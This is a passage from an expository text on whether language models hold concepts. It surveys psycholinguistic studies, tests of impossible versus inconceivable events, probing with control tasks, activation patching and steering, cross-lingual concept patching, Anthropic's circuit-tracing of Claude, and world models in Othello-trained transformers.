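People also favour associated words, so doing this doesn't show that a language model lacks the concept. In a 2012 study by Metusalem and others, participants read about a visit to an art museum that ended with someone waiting in a long line. The researchers sometimes replaced "line" with "painting" or "toothbrush". Neither word makes sense there, and people asked to complete the sentence were equally unlikely to suggest either. But measurements during reading indicated that people expected "painting" more than "toothbrush". Michaelov and Bergen found the same tendency in language models in 2022.

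People also notice when an associated word makes the event impossible. Hu and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Martin Paczynski and Gina Kuperberg, who recorded brain activity while people read about a bass "strummed by the drummer" or "strummed by the drum". Both endings produced an N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. Only "drum" also produced a later response called the P600, since a drum cannot strum anything. People may therefore first form expectations based partly on association and then notice that the event is impossible.

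A language model's probability for a word is more like a reader's early expectation than a considered judgement, so comparing it with ratings that people give after reading the whole sentence is somewhat unfair. But that probability is what a base model produces, and the question is whether producing it requires concepts. The human results suggest that early expectations draw on association even in people who have the concepts.

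### Impossible and inconceivable events

Models also distinguish between degrees of impossibility. Hu and colleagues wrote 70 phrases, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. For "washing your hair with", the endings were "shampoo", "detergent", "a rainbow" and "applause". Washing hair with a rainbow is physically impossible but could happen in a fairy tale, whereas it is hard to say what washing it with applause would mean.

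The researchers asked 149 people to sort the phrases, using the label "nonsense" for inconceivable events. Their labels matched the researchers' for 96% of probable phrases, 55% of improbable ones, 63% of impossible ones and 83% of inconceivable ones. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was from 0 to 100, and the ratings averaged 92 for probable events, 46 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones and 4.2 for inconceivable ones. The last two averages were statistically indistinguishable, so people must use something other than these estimates of likelihood to tell the impossible from the inconceivable.

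Five neural models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million weights to a Llama 3 with 70 billion, gave each of the four kinds of ending a lower probability than the one before. Frequency cannot explain this result, because the inconceivable endings were more common as phrases than the others, which should have raised their probabilities. An infini-gram model with 2.6 trillion tokens of text failed to separate the four kinds. Hu and colleagues concluded that the neural models were not simply using word co-occurrence.

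However, the infini-gram model's failure rules out only a lookup of exact phrases, which can't pool evidence from different wordings, as the speakeasy example showed. A word embedding can, and it would probably link washing hair more closely to detergent than to rainbows or applause. In this example the more closely associated ending is also the possible one, but in Michaelov and colleagues' hardest comparison it is the impossible one. That difference is enough to explain why models could tell improbable events from impossible ones in one study but did worse than chance in the other.

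Hu and colleagues also followed OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, through its training. It learned to separate impossible endings from inconceivable ones before it learned to separate improbable endings from impossible ones. Young children also have trouble telling the improbable from the impossible, though the researchers warn against equating a model's training with a child's development.

### What the probability of a sentence includes

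All these tests use the probability of a string of words as a guide to how possible or likely an event is. But a sentence can be probable even if the event never happens. Hu and colleagues give the example of a wizard who plucks a scale from his fire-breathing dragon, where "dragon" is easy to predict although dragons don't exist. Figurative language has the same effect, as when a critic writes that a singer bathed in applause. Conversely, people seldom mention things that everyone takes for granted. A man drinking beer from a shoe is more likely to be reported, each time it happens, than a man drinking it from a glass.

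For a possible event, it helps to think of a sentence's probability as a product:

P(sentence) ≈ P(a writer describes the event) × P(the writer uses these words for it)

The first factor depends on how often the event happens, whether it is worth mentioning, and what the text has been about. The second depends on how common the words are. A guest at a hotel might discover a cure, but a writer who reported it would probably call her a chemist. So "guest" would be an unlikely word even if guests often discovered cures. A low probability for the sentence is therefore only weak evidence that a model treats the event as unlikely.

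One remedy is to keep the test sentence the same and change what comes before it. EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), a test that Anna Ivanova and others published in 2024, does this. A similar item about the bar could put "The bar was now on his left" after either "The bar was in front of him. He turned right" or "The bar was in front of him. He turned left". The frequency of the words in the test sentence cannot favour either context, because the sentence is identical in both. A preference for repeated words would favour the wrong context, which contains "left". All twenty open models that Ivanova and others tested did worse than people, and they did particularly badly on spatial relations. Newer models may have closed the gap.

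Another remedy is to ask the model directly which event is possible. The result then also depends on whether the model can interpret the question and answer it, which puts small base models at a disadvantage. In 2023 Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared the two methods and found that models' answers to questions about sentences often disagreed with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. The answers were generally a poorer guide to what the models had learned. With assistants, questions may instead overestimate what the model learned from predicting words, because training on instructions rewards good answers and an assistant that writes out its reasoning can check a continuation before accepting it. Claude's remark about boxes and pens is evidence that an assistant can state the right reason, but not that a base model uses that reason when it assigns a probability to the next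 word.

### A mop made of plastic bags

Some knowledge of objects is easier to test with questions. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (Musker and Pavlick, 2023) examined whether models know how an object's form and use are connected. It used an experiment that Chaigneau and others ran with people in 2004, based on a theory about words for man-made things. According to the theory, people link four factors: what someone made the object for, its physical structure, what the user wants to achieve, and what the user does with it. Structure and action affect the outcome directly, while the maker's purpose affects it mainly through the structure and the user's goal mainly through the action.

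In one story, Jane makes an object to wipe up spilled water by tying thick cloth to a four-foot stick. Later John tries to wipe up a spill by pressing the cloth against the water. Other versions change one factor, such as replacing the cloth with plastic bags. Participants then judge whether John probably wiped up the water, whether the story illustrates the function of a mop and whether "mop" is a suitable name for the object. Changing the structure should matter a great deal, since plastic bags don't absorb water. Jane's intention should matter much less, because the cloth would soak up the water even if she had never meant to make a mop.

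GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's when it used the same seven-point scale. The object's structure had the most influence on the choice of name for both people and GPT-4. GPT-3 did better with yes-or-no answers than with the scale, and its correlation was 0.81. But Musker and Pavlick also compared structure with the maker's purpose, and action with the user's goal, for each of the three questions. GPT-3 matched the theory in only four of these six comparisons.

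GPT-3 used the words "mop", "pencil" and "whistle" competently in ordinary contexts, so competent use of a word doesn't guarantee this kind of causal knowledge. GPT-4's success is harder to interpret because the model had training beyond next-word prediction, the stories covered only three objects, and the original experiment was nearly twenty years old. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude from such tests that a model processes words as people do. But it is hard to explain by word association why the maker's purpose should matter less than the material, since wiping up water is closely associated with mops in either case.

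### Reading passages without their content words

Another way to limit word association is to remove most of the words that have associations. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a passage with made-up ones and asked AI assistants to translate the result into English. The replacements were random, but a repeated word always got the same substitute, and endings such as "-ed" and "-ing" were kept. One model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" back to the original sentence, "He dragged a spare chair".

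Some of the texts had appeared too recently to be in the models' training data, so the models could not simply recall them. One was a report about an American football player who had recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards. In the altered version, he "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, recovered the receptions and the yards, and worked out that a team was offering the player a one-year deal for $12 million. The numbers, the dollar sign and the little words around them were enough to suggest football. But Gemini often got the details wrong. It named two teams that weren't in the report and described seven years of relative mediocrity as "steady growth".

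Another passage came from a person in the Netherlands who wanted to know whether a kind of breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a story about someone wondering whether the flavouring MSG was safe to eat in the United States. The food and country were wrong, but the story correctly described a shopper trying to find out whether something they had bought was safe. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored the word "Netherlands", o3's version became very close to the original, except that the meat was beef instead of pork.

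An infini-gram model would fail on these passages because the made-up words match nothing in its index. Embeddings of single words would also help little, since there is no record of which words appear near a new word. The assistants must have used the arrangement of the sentences and the few remaining ordinary words. They also needed knowledge of the situations that such arrangements describe, such as someone buying something in a shop, trying it at home, reading the packet and starting to worry. This sequence resembles one of Schank's scripts, with roles that different people and things can fill.

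It does not show that the models check whether an event is possible, because they produced the most typical story that fitted the pattern, and typical stories are nearly always possible. Gemini's only evidence for "steady growth" was that it is a natural thing to write about an athlete's earlier seasons. In the parking-ticket test, the right answer was untypical, so a preference for typical answers would not have led a model to it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe their translations as illustrations and say that full results will follow, so it isn't yet clear how often the models do this well. They argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. This matters for the bar sentence because a model can learn patterns of roles and events, not only patterns of words.

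### Minimal pairs for the bar

The same methods can produce better tests than the original sentence. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, so a difference in a model's probabilities shows what the model is sensitive to. Each example below has a gap, and the test compares the probabilities the model gives there to the two words in the second column.

| Text | Expected result | What it tests |
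|---|---|---|
| The customer at the bar was served by the ___ | "plumber" is more probable than "cocktail" | Whether the model prefers someone who could serve a customer to something that fits the topic |
| The bar had run out of glasses, so he drank his beer from a ___ | "vase" is more probable than "coaster" | Whether the model uses what an object can hold |
| "The bar was in the bag" or "The bag was in the bar" | "He unwrapped the bar and took a bite" is more probable after the first | Whether the model uses relative size to choose between the meanings of "bar" |
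| "He walked from the hotel to the bar" or "He walked to the hotel from the bar", then "Now he was at the ___" | "bar" is more probable after the first and "hotel" after the second | Whether the model follows the movement |
| "He walked into the bar to have a" or "He phoned the bar to have a" | "drink" is more probable after the first | Whether the model connects drinking there with being there |
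| "The bank was now a bar, with stools and beer taps. He went in to have a" or "The bar was now a bank, with desks and cash machines. He went in to have a" | "drink" is more probable after the first | Whether the model relies on what a place is now rather than on what it used to be |
| He went to the zawk, ordered a ghanc and drank it. At midnight the owner locked the ___ | "zawk" is more probable than "ghanc" | Whether the model can work out which new word names the place |

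Frequency could still distort the second test, because "vase" and "coaster" may not be equally common. A researcher could measure how much the bar sentence raises each word above its probability in a neutral context, such as "On the table there was a":

score = log [p(vase | bar sentence) / p(vase | neutral)] − log [p(coaster | bar sentence) / p(coaster | neutral)]

A positive score means that the bar sentence favours the vase more than the coaster. Word association still affects the score and should lower it, since people write about coasters and beer together far more than about vases and beer. In the test with made-up words, the researcher can swap "zawk" and "ghanc" in half the trials.

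The movement test rules out the shortcut of choosing the last place mentioned. Both versions name the hotel first and the bar second, so a model that used this shortcut would answer "bar" each time and get one of them wrong. But a model that used a cruder rule, taking the place named after "to" as his location, would still pass both, and only sentences in which he turns back would expose it. Because a single pair can rule out only one shortcut, a researcher would need many variations, with pubs, airports and kitchens as well as bars, before concluding that a model keeps track of where people go.

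## Looking inside language models for concepts

The models that gave "brake" a higher probability than "explorer" may still have encoded the fact that a brake can't issue a parking ticket. To find out, researchers have to read the models' hidden states and then change them.

### A probe that learns the answer by itself

A probe learns to predict a label, such as a part of speech, from a language model's saved hidden states, while the model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe scores each label by multiplying the numbers in the hidden state by a set of weights and adding up the results. More powerful probes are small neural networks.

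But a powerful probe may learn the task instead of reading the answer off the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this happens with ELMo, an early language model. In their real task, the probe labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

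| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task. But the large neural network can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second, perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

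Control tasks rest on the assumption that hidden states contain nothing that helps predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding that a method that had seemed highly selective on another test scored 74% at predicting randomly assigned parts of speech. Hidden states preserve which word the model has just read, and that word alone determines the random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property being probed. Even if they do encode it, the model may never use it.

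### Changing a hidden state

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. They run the model on two texts and save the hidden states from the first. They then rerun the second text, replacing the hidden state at a chosen token and layer with a saved one. The remaining layers process the replaced state, and the researchers compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those from the second text's original run. A more selective version replaces only one component of the hidden state. Researchers can also remove a component (ablation) or add a fixed list of numbers to the state (steering).

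All of these methods can mislead. A whole hidden state encodes many properties, so copying it doesn't show which of them mattered. A large enough change will disturb a model's predictions whatever the change represents. And removing one component may have no effect because the same information survives elsewhere in the hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore rejects the removal of a single direction as a test of whether a model needs the information. Training a new probe after the removal shows whether any of the information is left.

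### Beakers and treasure chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used both methods to test whether language models track the situation a text describes. They took BART and T5, which had already learned to restore missing or damaged passages in ordinary text, and trained them further on two kinds of text. Each Alchemy passage lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green" and so on), then gives human-written instructions for pouring, draining and mixing them. The model has to predict the next instruction. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player moves among rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. The model predicts both the player's actions and the game's responses.

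The text seldom states the facts that the probe had to recover. For example, after "drain 2 from the second beaker", the passage doesn't state that the second beaker is empty. To look for this fact, the researchers averaged the hidden states for the words that had described the beaker at the start. These early hidden states can reflect later instructions because BART and T5 process their input in both directions, unlike the models behind today's chatbots. The researchers also ran each possible fact, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", through the same model to turn it into a list of numbers. A linear probe then picked the fact that best matched the beaker's averaged hidden states. In TextWorld, the probe instead labelled each fact as true, false or unknown.

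The table shows the percentage of individual beakers or objects for which the probe got every fact right, and the percentage of whole situations in which it made no mistakes. For the networks without general training, the table shows the best result among several designs.

| | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, whole situation | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
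| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network trained only on Alchemy or TextWorld | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Many beakers stay as they were, so a program that ignores every instruction gets 62.7% of them right. A probe that reads T5's hidden states gets about 13 points more. This gain is real, because the same kind of probe gained almost nothing from a network with random weights. However, the probe recovered the full set of beakers only one time in seven. Most of the gain came from general training on ordinary text, since T5 did nearly as well on single beakers before it was trained on Alchemy.

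Li and colleagues also tested whether each object's state is stored with the words for that object. In Alchemy it mostly was, since the probe barely did better than guessing the most common state when it had to read one beaker's contents from the description of another. In TextWorld, reading one object's state from mentions of another, such as a chest's state from mentions of a key, reduced T5's accuracy on single objects only from 94.6% to 93.2%. So the information about beakers resembles a separate record for each one, whereas information about the games is spread more widely.

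The intervention used pairs of Alchemy passages with the same opening description. For example, one passage ended by draining the first beaker, and the other by draining the second. The researchers ran the model on both, then replaced the first passage's hidden states for the second beaker's description with those from the second passage. No text had produced this mixture, but if the hidden states represented the beakers' contents, the mixture should represent both beakers as empty, and the model should stop generating instructions to pour from either. With the mixture, 75.4% of T5's instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% with the two passages' unmixed hidden states. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

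This was early evidence that a language model's representation of a situation affects what it writes. The experiment doesn't fully identify that representation, because the researchers copied everything in the hidden states for the description. Those states could record that an instruction had drained the beaker without representing the beaker as empty. A model that simply avoided recently drained beakers would then pass the test. The researchers also note that the experiment doesn't show whether the models' bad predictions come from errors in the represented situation.

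### A direction for the impossible

The study by Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, applies these methods to sentences of the parking-ticket kind. They started from the phrases that Hu and colleagues had written, with probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable versions, such as chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire or yesterday. For each pair of categories they recorded the model's hidden states at the full stop of each sentence and averaged the differences:

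v = (1/n) Σ [h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

The result is a direction, v, in the space of hidden states. To compare two new sentences, the researchers multiplied each hidden state by v, entry by entry, and added up the products. The sentence with the higher total counted as the more probable kind. Because this method only takes an average, it has much less room than a neural probe to learn the task by itself, though the researchers did use the original phrases to choose the best layer.

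They then used the directions on three other collections of sentences, which broke different rules. The original impossible events violated physical laws, whereas one new collection described people about to be born with two wings. The inconceivable sentences in the other two described lifeless things doing what only living things can do. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions separated every tested pair of categories at least as well as the probability of the sentence did. Results were mixed in smaller models, where probability separated probable from inconceivable sentences better than the directions did.

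Two of the collections contained tricky sentence pairs. One had reversed sentences, like the pair about the teacher and the laptop, and both the directions and the probabilities handled these well. The other paired an impossible but related word with a possible but unrelated one, as in "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and "by the traveler". The model systematically gave the impossible sentence a higher probability, but the directions reliably identified the possible one. A simpler method, which used the main patterns of variation in the hidden states for ordinary text, also did well on this second collection but not on the reversed sentences.

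A model can therefore distinguish the impossible sentence from a possible one and still give the impossible sentence the higher probability. One reason is that the model assigns a probability to "microscope" before that word is in the text, while the researchers read the hidden state at the full stop, after the model had processed the word. To use the distinction in its prediction, the model would have to work out in advance whether each candidate word would make the event possible. The experiments on human readers suggested a similar order.

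The other reason is that a word's score depends on more than whether the event is possible. Suppose that "microscope" gets 5 points for fitting the topic and loses 2 because the event is impossible, while "traveler" gets 1 for the topic and 1 for being possible. (Real scores may not divide so neatly.) The totals are 3 and 2, so "microscope" is e (about 2.7) times as probable, despite the penalty for impossibility.

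Lepori and colleagues also predicted how many people would call an event possible. They used either the positions of sentences along their directions or the sentences' probabilities, both from a Gemma model with 9 billion weights.

| Someone is about to... | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
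| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Sentence probability hardly separates cars from clouds, because so much besides possibility affects it.

To test whether the directions affect what a model writes, the researchers added them to the hidden states of two small models while the models completed 30 sentences. Gemma normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with a spoon or a bottle of milk. When it was pushed towards the impossible, its completions included a song and a video game, and when it was pushed towards the inconceivable, they included a smile. Steering failed in other cases. For example, a Llama model pushed towards the inconceivable still completed a sentence about hitting a ball with a bat. Overall, completions steered towards the improbable were the most probable under the original model,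 followed by the impossible and then the inconceivable, as expected. That order is encouraging, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary. They compared steering only with no steering, and a random direction of the same length might also have produced strange endings.

### From German to Chinese without the words

Sentences about clouds and laptops test what follows from a combination of words. A concept should also stay the same when all the words change, as they do in translation. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 prompts with five example translations followed by a word to translate. One prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese.

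The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the "book" prompt and put it in the same place in the "lemon" prompt. Doing this in the early layers had no effect, and the model answered with the Chinese word for lemon. In the middle layers the answer became the Italian word for lemon, and in the later layers it became the Italian word for book. The output language therefore appears in that token's hidden state at an earlier layer than the concept does. When the researchers instead replaced the hidden states at the word to be translated with those from the "book" prompt, only the concept changed, and the model answered with the Chinese word for book.

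To test whether this was still a German version of the concept that the model could translate, they averaged the hidden states for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages, and patched in the average. If each language had its own version, the average should be a muddle. Instead, it raised the probability of the right Chinese word, whereas averaging several prompts in the same pair of languages did not. The same happened in all the other models they tested. Given the averaged state in a prompt for definitions, the model could also define the concept about as well as when it was given the word.

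Anthropic reported that the proportion of internal features shared between languages was more than twice as high in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model as in a smaller model.

These results are good evidence that some hidden states stand for a kind of thing rather than a particular word. Dumas and colleagues note that they studied only very simple concepts, and no words that belong to a single language. The method would suit "bar", which French translates as *bar* for the drinking place and *barre* for the gymnast's bar. If researchers patched the hidden state at "bar" from a sentence about a gymnast into a French translation prompt, the translation would show which kind of bar the state stood for. The working definition of a concept also requires much more than translating a word, such as inferring that a man in a bar can order a beer.

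### Texas, spiders and other unspoken steps

Inference is easier to see when the relevant concept doesn't appear in the text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the words "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin", or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

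The researchers built a substitute for parts of the model. It used 30 million features, each active for only a few kinds of text. They labelled the features based on the passages that activated them, then traced which features influenced which others. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with "capital" features to favour the word "Austin". The "Dallas" features also favoured "Austin" directly, so the model used both reasoning and a shortcut.

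Because the substitute model only approximates the original, the researchers checked the route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" by changing the original model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" can't explain. They stress that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

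In July 2026, Gurnee and others at Anthropic extended this work in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the hidden states that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. They could then compare a hidden state with these directions to list words that the model was ready to use but had not written.

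For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the components for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and the most probable answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, before the model had computed the number of legs.

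Another experiment comes closer to testing for concepts, defined as things that support many inferences. The same swap inside the model, replacing "France" with "China", changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the method succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

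In the experiment that bears most directly on the bar sentence, the researchers gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model only had to continue the passage, the swap had no effect, and it went on in fluent Spanish. Continuing Spanish text requires information about which language it is, so the model must have used that information in a different form from the one that supports flexible answers.

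"He went to the bar to have a" may be a similar case. A model could complete this sentence without using its representation of a bar, even if it uses that representation to answer questions about licensing laws. But completing the sentence about spinning webs is also next-word prediction, and the unspoken concept did affect the prediction there. How much a model relies on such a concept seems to depend on what completing the text requires.

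In both studies, Anthropic examined its own models, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way because the weights are not public. The models were also trained as assistants, so their training went beyond next-word prediction. Outside work gives the findings some support. According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers have found a very similar two-step route from Dallas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which outsiders can inspect but which is also a trained assistant. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the newer method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

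### When the mapping does the work

Even a successful intervention may not show that a model follows a particular procedure. Researchers who claim that it does, such as by finding the state and then its capital, need a mapping between the steps of the procedure and the model's hidden states. They then change the result of a step, use the mapping to change the hidden state to match, and count how often the output is what the procedure predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and others, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any procedure fits any network perfectly if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes.

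The main condition is that different inputs always produce different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the whole text from the hidden state, compute where the man in the story is, and convert a change of location into a hidden state that produces the desired output. All the knowledge about his location would be in the mapping. In experiments on two simple tasks, Sutter and others obtained a nearly perfect fit even with networks whose weights were random, and the mappings also worked on examples that were not used to train them.

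The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to perform the computation themselves. Sutter and others accept this restriction where there is reason to believe that the model stores the information linearly. Otherwise, they think researchers may have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has yet found non-linear representations of this causal kind in a language model trained on ordinary text, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers may have missed non-linear representations by looking mainly for linear ones.

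The objection has little force against the studies described here. Lepori and colleagues used averages, and Dumas and colleagues copied hidden states from one prompt to another without a trained mapping. Li and colleagues used a linear probe and showed that it did much worse on a network with random weights. The objection is still a good reason to run the comparison with a random-weight network every time.

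### Moving the man from the bar to his room

None of these studies tests whether a model represents the movement in "He went to the bar". An experiment could compare it with "He thought about the bar", which names the same place but leaves the man where he was. With only this pair, a probe could learn to give one answer for "went" and another for "thought" without detecting where the man is. Swapping his starting place and the bar in half the stories prevents this, because neither verb then always goes with the same location.

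| Story | Where Tom is |
|---|---|
| Tom was in his room. He went to the bar. | Bar |
| Tom was in his room. He thought about the bar. | Room |
| Tom was in the bar. He went to his room. | Room |
| Tom was in the bar. He thought about his room. | Bar |

The verb alone predicts the character's location only half the time, and so does the last place named. Even a linear rule that adds separate evidence from the verb and the place can get at most three of the four stories right. Each story would continue with a neutral sentence, such as "The clock struck nine", and the researchers would train a linear probe on every layer's hidden states at that sentence. They would then test the probe on new verbs, such as "strolled to" and "read about", and on other stories with kitchens and airports.

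The probe's results should be compared with several controls. One is a probe on a network with random weights. *Refit the Probe* used another, shuffling whole sequences of labels between texts. In a task that involves tracking how three things are rearranged, a probe trained on the shuffled labels stayed at the baseline of about 18%, while one trained on the correct labels reached 94% on a transformer. If the stories vary in length, the researchers should also check how much a probe can learn from a token's position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this by giving all the hidden states at one position the same random label.

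If the probe succeeds, the next step is to swap the location. Let A be the story in which Tom goes from his room to the bar, and B the one in which he only thinks about it. If d is the direction that separates "bar" from "room", scaled to length one, the researchers would replace A's hidden state with

h′ = h_A + [(h_B − h_A) · d] d

The part in square brackets is the difference between the two stories along d, so this gives A the location from B and changes nothing else. Researchers would have to make this change at every token after the second sentence and at several layers, because the model could otherwise recover the location from the earlier words.

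The text would then go on: "Now he was in the". Let L be the logarithm of p(bar)/p(room) at that point. The share of the difference that the swap accounts for is

F = (L_swapped − L_A) / (L_B − L_A)

If L is 2 in story A, −1 in story B and −0.4 after the swap, then F is 0.8, so the swap moved the prediction 80% of the way from story A's value to story B's.

A high F might only mean that the direction makes the model write "room" instead of "bar". A better test uses a continuation in which neither word is the answer. After "The maid knocked on the door of his room, and", the swap should make the model more likely to write that Tom answers and less likely to write that nobody does. It should not affect how the model continues "His favourite place in the hotel was the", because that answer doesn't depend on where he is. If the story also mentions Anna, who is in the bar throughout, predictions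 about her should stay the same. The researchers should also try random directions of the same size, and swaps between stories with different verbs but the same outcome, such as "went to" and "walked to". Neither should change the model's predictions much.

These tests look for a location, which is the result of the movement. To look for the action itself, researchers could average the hidden states at the verb in "went to", "walked to" and "drove to", and patch the average into "He thought about the bar". If the model has something like Schank's PTRANS, a single representation for every kind of travel, its later predictions should place Tom in the bar. The same patch in the stories that start in the bar should place him in his room. If the predictions shifted towards the bar in both cases, the patch would have added an association with bars rather than a change of place.

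## Models trained on worlds whose rules are fully known

In the stories about Tom, researchers know where Tom is, but they can't list everything that is true in a story or work out the right probability for every continuation. Both are possible in a board game, because a list of moves leads to exactly one position and the rules determine which moves can come next. Researchers can therefore compare a model's hidden states with the true position, and the moves it predicts with all the legal moves. Shai and colleagues had the same advantage with their hidden Markov models, but those had at most five hidden states. Games and street maps have far more, and they include something closer to objects, places and actions.

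### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out.

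Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model learned to predict the next square. It had one token for each of the 60 squares on which players can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. In games it had not seen, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second model, trained on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, made illegal predictions 5% of the time.

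Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorise. As a further check, the researchers trained a model on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, thereby excluding a quarter of possible games. The model had seen none of the test sequences, but its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of every square from the hidden states. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares, little better than linear probes trained on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for the random network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, compares this to discovering how a crow outside the window keeps calling out legal moves when it can hear the players but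 not see the board. The explanation is a grid of two kinds of seeds on the ground, arranged like the current position.

To test whether the model used its grid, the researchers changed the hidden states until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, then checked the predicted moves against the rules for the altered board. Counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for predictions from the unchanged hidden states checked against the same board. On boards that no legal game can produce, the change reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. A model that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would have had no basis for predicting legal moves on these boards, so this is strong evidence that the model works out legal moves from a representation of the board.

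### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. With discs labelled this way, linear probes were right about more than 99% of squares from the fourth layer onwards, according to Singh, Wen and colleagues in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

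A disc that belongs to the player about to move is black on black's turn and white on white's turn. A probe therefore has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is to recover its colour, and a linear probe can't do this by adding up separate evidence from each. Li and colleagues had looked for the categories people use to describe the board, but the model classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move. This suits its task because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players. Someone looking for "bar" in a language model could make the same mistake if the model's own category were something like "place where the person now being described can get served".

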